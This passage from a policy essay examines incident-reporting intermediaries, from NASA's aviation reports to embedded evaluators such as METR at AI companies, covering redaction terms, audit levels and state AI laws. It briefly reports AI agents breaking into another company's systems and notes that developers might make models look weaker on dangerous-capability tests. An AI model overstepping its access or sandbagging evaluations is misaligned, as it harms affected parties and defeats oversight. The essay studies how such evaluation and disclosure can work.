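- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years,
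- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days.

Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $10,000, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the FAA will hear of a mistake from someone else. Filing a report protects the pilot from the suspension without changing that chance, so it is worth $200, more than enough to justify filling in a form. If nobody else could have noticed the mistake, filing is worth nothing to the pilot, and NASA has to rely on goodwill. The incentive is therefore weakest for the incidents that the FAA is least likely to learn about otherwise. There is no incentive to report deliberate violations, because they never qualify for protection.

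The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports, and NASA had issued 7,436 safety alerts, or one for every 278 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but people often act anyway. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge an "X" marking a piece of pavement that pilots might mistake for part of a taxiway.

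A similar office might not be able to collect information about costs or capabilities from firms. When a pilot reports a confusing chart, both the pilot and the FAA want a better one. The river plant and its regulator wanted different limits, and removing the plant's name from its report would not have changed that. The regulator also needed to know which plant the report came from to set that plant's limit.

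### Flight data that airlines pool

Flight recorders pick up things that pilots miss and so can't report. Since 2007, American airlines have pooled recorder data and employees' safety reports in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and gives the FAA and the airlines results for the industry as a whole. An airline can compare its own rate of badly judged landing approaches with the industry's rate, but can't see any other airline's rate.

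Feedback like this could help competitors collude if it concerned fares. Feedback on landing approaches is much less likely to, because an airline that learns its approaches are worse than average has a reason to retrain its pilots but not to raise its prices.

The FAA's rules also protect airlines that have an approved programme for analysing their own recorder data. The agency may not use that data in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

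Pooling flight-recorder data gives pilots less discretion over what to disclose, since the recorder registers a bad approach whether or not the pilot mentions it. But airlines still choose whether to join, and the FAA receives patterns that don't identify who was at fault. It can use these patterns to decide which procedures to change across the industry, but it needs its own inspectors to decide whether a particular airline is fit to fly.

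### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this an embedded assessment if the evaluators have about as much access to internal systems, staff and documents as the developer's own risk assessors. They date the first one to March 2026, when one employee of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent three weeks examining some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. It was a one-off, and a follow-up was only tentatively planned.

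The second took place at OpenAI in July and August, after the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

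OpenAI originally planned to have the evaluators on its premises for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI decided which dates the review would cover, and excluded its own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. Charnock and colleagues add that the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

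OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also stated publicly that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers can't check that statement, but METR would damage its reputation if it were false.

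METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. It reports raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it doesn't need the companies' money, but it does need their permission to investigate. The investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator that refuses fees can still lose access by displeasing the firm, which most auditors do not admit.

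### More access, more redactions

Later engagements have been longer. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, and METR published the results in October. Anthropic signed an eight-week agreement, with an option to extend, for METR to investigate incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information.

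The largest so far ran at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR again took no payment. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had access like an employee's. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto its conclusions.

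Two of METR's publications from that autumn show how much the terms can vary, even with the same company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it, though it redacted nothing.

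METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out two weeks later. Anthropic could again redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

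The veto did not make Anthropic more open. The earlier reviewers had seen only one document, so they had less confidential information to reveal. An evaluator with deeper access will reach better-supported conclusions but will be able to publish less of the evidence for them.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers, the danger described in Ding's model of warnings. This reason is plausible, but outsiders can't test it. Charnock and colleagues summarise an earlier proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for narrower redaction rights. Unlike a right to redact anything non-public, the proposal would bar a developer from removing a finding just because it was unfavourable. The developer could still redact material that was commercially sensitive, security-sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party.

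A true summary can also mislead by being vague. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up that AI gave the company's research as significant, but less than a doubling. Readers could not tell from this whether the speed-up was 1.2 times or 1.97 times. METR had access to the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In the private version, Anthropic called its estimate more likely too high than too low, but also said that a figure above 2 was plausible.

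The distinction matters most near a threshold that triggers action. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When a firm is close to a threshold, an intermediary should report the estimate and its uncertainty, or at least that the result was close.

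### Four levels of public reporting

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four amounts that the public might learn from an embedded assessment.

| Level | What the evaluator publishes | What a reader can judge |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that the assessment took place | Nothing |
| Statement | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | That someone looked |
| Summary report | The scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | What the evaluator concluded |
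| Detailed report | All of the above, with methods, evidence and reasoning | Whether the conclusions follow |

The developer gets the full findings at every level. The lower levels may make developers more willing to take part, but they also make the findings easier to ignore. A bare statement that an assessment took place can also mislead the public into thinking it went well.

One possible compromise is an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings but still lets the evaluator disclose the evaluation's purpose and dates. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer could use the clause to suppress bad news. But blocking a report is itself informative if everyone knows the report exists.

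Suppose 50 of 100 developers host an assessment, and 20 per cent of both hosts and non-hosts have a serious fault. The 10 faulty hosts block the findings, and the other 40 publish. If nobody has to disclose that an assessment took place, outsiders cannot tell those 10 from the 50 that never had one, and a silent developer has a one-in-three chance of being faulty. If disclosure is compulsory, outsiders can see which 10 blocked their findings and infer that they have serious faults. In practice, some developers would block a harmless report to protect a trade secret, so the inference would be weaker. Disclosure works best if the evaluator announces the assessment before it starts, when the developer does not yet know the result.

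Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have narrow rights to redact them, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. The developer would also publish its plans for acting on the recommendations.

In the March pilot, Anthropic acted quickly on some of METR's findings, but the public report describes no formal procedure to follow if the company refused to act. After a serious finding, Charnock and colleagues would make a senior employee accountable for the response and let evaluators take unresolved concerns to the board. As the practice matures, they would send the most serious unresolved cases to a government body.

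Going to the government, the last step, would make the evaluator's findings matter more, but it would give the developer a reason to show the evaluator less. Agreeing on access rights beforehand limits this problem, because the developer then has to refuse a specific request, and the evaluator can report the refusal. The threshold for going to the government also has to be clear from the start. A developer that cannot tell which findings will reach the government may be as guarded in every interview as it would be with the government.

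### How much assurance an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), which came out before the first embedded assessment, proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of practice at the time and recommends it as a baseline for all developers of advanced models. AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of the whole organisation instead of single models. In its autumn work at Anthropic, METR had much of the access that AAL-2 calls for, but it addressed one question rather than the company's safety and security as a whole.

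Auditors could rule out deception large enough to affect their conclusions only at the highest level, AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues say neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was yet feasible. A developer could therefore pass an audit at a lower level while hiding a capability. The audit would still make hiding harder, because auditors can compare model internals, training records, the allocation of computing power and staff interviews, and the developer would have to keep all of them consistent.

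To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They would use standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Their plan is to publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Giving it to regulators needs care, because they would learn everything the intermediary was supposed to filter out, which brings back the ratchet effect. If a regulator needs the full report only to check the auditor's work, it could send an inspector who does not take part in licensing decisions.

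Audits also go out of date, because an AI system can change enough within days or weeks to make an accurate conclusion misleading. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay permanently. They compare this with American nuclear plants, which each have at least two resident federal inspectors, and with the largest American banks, where supervisors are continuously on site. Those inspectors and supervisors have legal authority to be there, whereas METR stays by agreement with the company.

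Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated the incident at OpenAI, raises a more basic objection. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method of measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. An evaluator who judges that an AI system is safe is giving an expert opinion, whereas an auditor who certifies a plant's emissions can at least point to an agreed way of measuring them. If the developer redacts the evidence, other experts can't say whether they would have reached the same opinion.

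### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It makes the state's Office of Emergency Services the recipient of two kinds of confidential information.

- Large developers must send it summaries of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.
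- Developers of frontier models, large or small, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

California's public-records law does not apply to these documents, which removes the fear of public disclosure that stopped many vendors from answering the AI FactSheet candidly. But the office may pass the documents on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of the act. The office is therefore a much less independent recipient of developers' reports than NASA is of pilots' reports. The act also offers no waiver like the FAA's to a developer whose report reveals a violation.

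The developer writes the summary itself, about assessments that it designed. The duty to send a summary doesn't cover risks that the developer never assessed, so the developer can still keep the state from learning about a risk by not assessing it.

From 2027 the office must also produce an annual report on the incidents, containing only anonymised, combined information. The first report is not yet due. Few companies build models of this kind, so anonymity may be as hard to maintain as it was when figures for three plants were combined into one total.

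Illinois takes a different approach in SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues list among the legal requirements for outside evaluation. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with that part of the law. Passing the audit would show that a developer has met these legal duties, but it wouldn't establish that its models are safe. Because the developer retains the auditor, the state should watch for the problem that made Gujarat's audits unreliable.

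The federal government has no intermediary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

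The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't answer most of the six questions. Developers may know the procedure better, but they have seen that the government can stop a model's release. A developer that expects a strong test result to delay its launch has a reason to make the model look weaker, and there is no third party between it and the agency that will act on the result.

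### Compare reports with what an inspector finds

The number of reports does not show how many incidents went unreported. Pilots and other aviation workers sent NASA 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020. This 39 per cent drop does not mean that flying became that much safer, because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet and there were fewer flights to report on. A rise is just as ambiguous, since it may come from more incidents, more traffic or greater willingness to report.

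Random inspections matched to voluntary reports can separate these explanations. Suppose a regulator gets 60 reports of leaks from chemical plants in a year. Its inspectors examine a random tenth of the plants and find 24 leaks, of which the plants had reported six. Plants therefore report about a quarter of their leaks, and the true total is about

60 ÷ (6/24) = 240.

The next year the plants send in 90 reports. If inspectors again find 24 leaks and nine of them match a report, the number of leaks has not changed and the plants have become more candid. If inspectors find 36 leaks and nine match a report, the plants are as candid as before and leaks have risen by half.

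The estimate is fair even if inspectors miss some leaks, as long as plants are equally likely to report the leaks inspectors find and the leaks they miss. But large leaks are usually both easier to find and harder to keep quiet about. The inspections then make plants look more candid than they are, and the estimate of 240 is too low.

An intermediary that removes names and dates has to do the matching first. NASA already combines several reports of the same event into one record, so it could in principle also match reports to recorder data before it removes the names and dates. It would then only need to publish the share of reports that matched.

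A clean sample has limits too. If an evaluator reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts of an AI agent's work and finds no misconduct, it can be 95 per cent confident that misconduct occurs in fewer than 1 per cent of all the agent's transcripts. A developer with a million transcripts could still have nearly 10,000 bad ones. If the developer chose the 300, the evaluator can't draw even that conclusion. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator would recognise misconduct.

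Other kinds of evidence need other comparisons.

| Evidence | What it leaves out | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A clean assessment at a time the developer chose | How the systems run at other times | Unannounced visits on random dates |
| A report with important evidence redacted | Whether that evidence supports the conclusion | A second evaluator who reads the full version under the same secrecy rules |
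| A developer's summary of its own risk assessments | Risks it never assessed | Tests that an outsider designs and runs |
| A failed test of a dangerous capability | Ability that the developer held back | The model's performance on related work for paying customers, or for the developer itself |
| An audit of compliance with a published framework | Dangers that the framework omits | A check of real incidents against the framework's list of risks |

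Some of these comparisons are hard to arrange. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may need time to vet visitors and prepare secure equipment, which makes a truly unannounced visit difficult. The developer could instead vet evaluators and issue their equipment at the start of the year, then let them choose when to visit. Evaluators who already work in the building can simply pick at random each week which logs to read and whom to interview.
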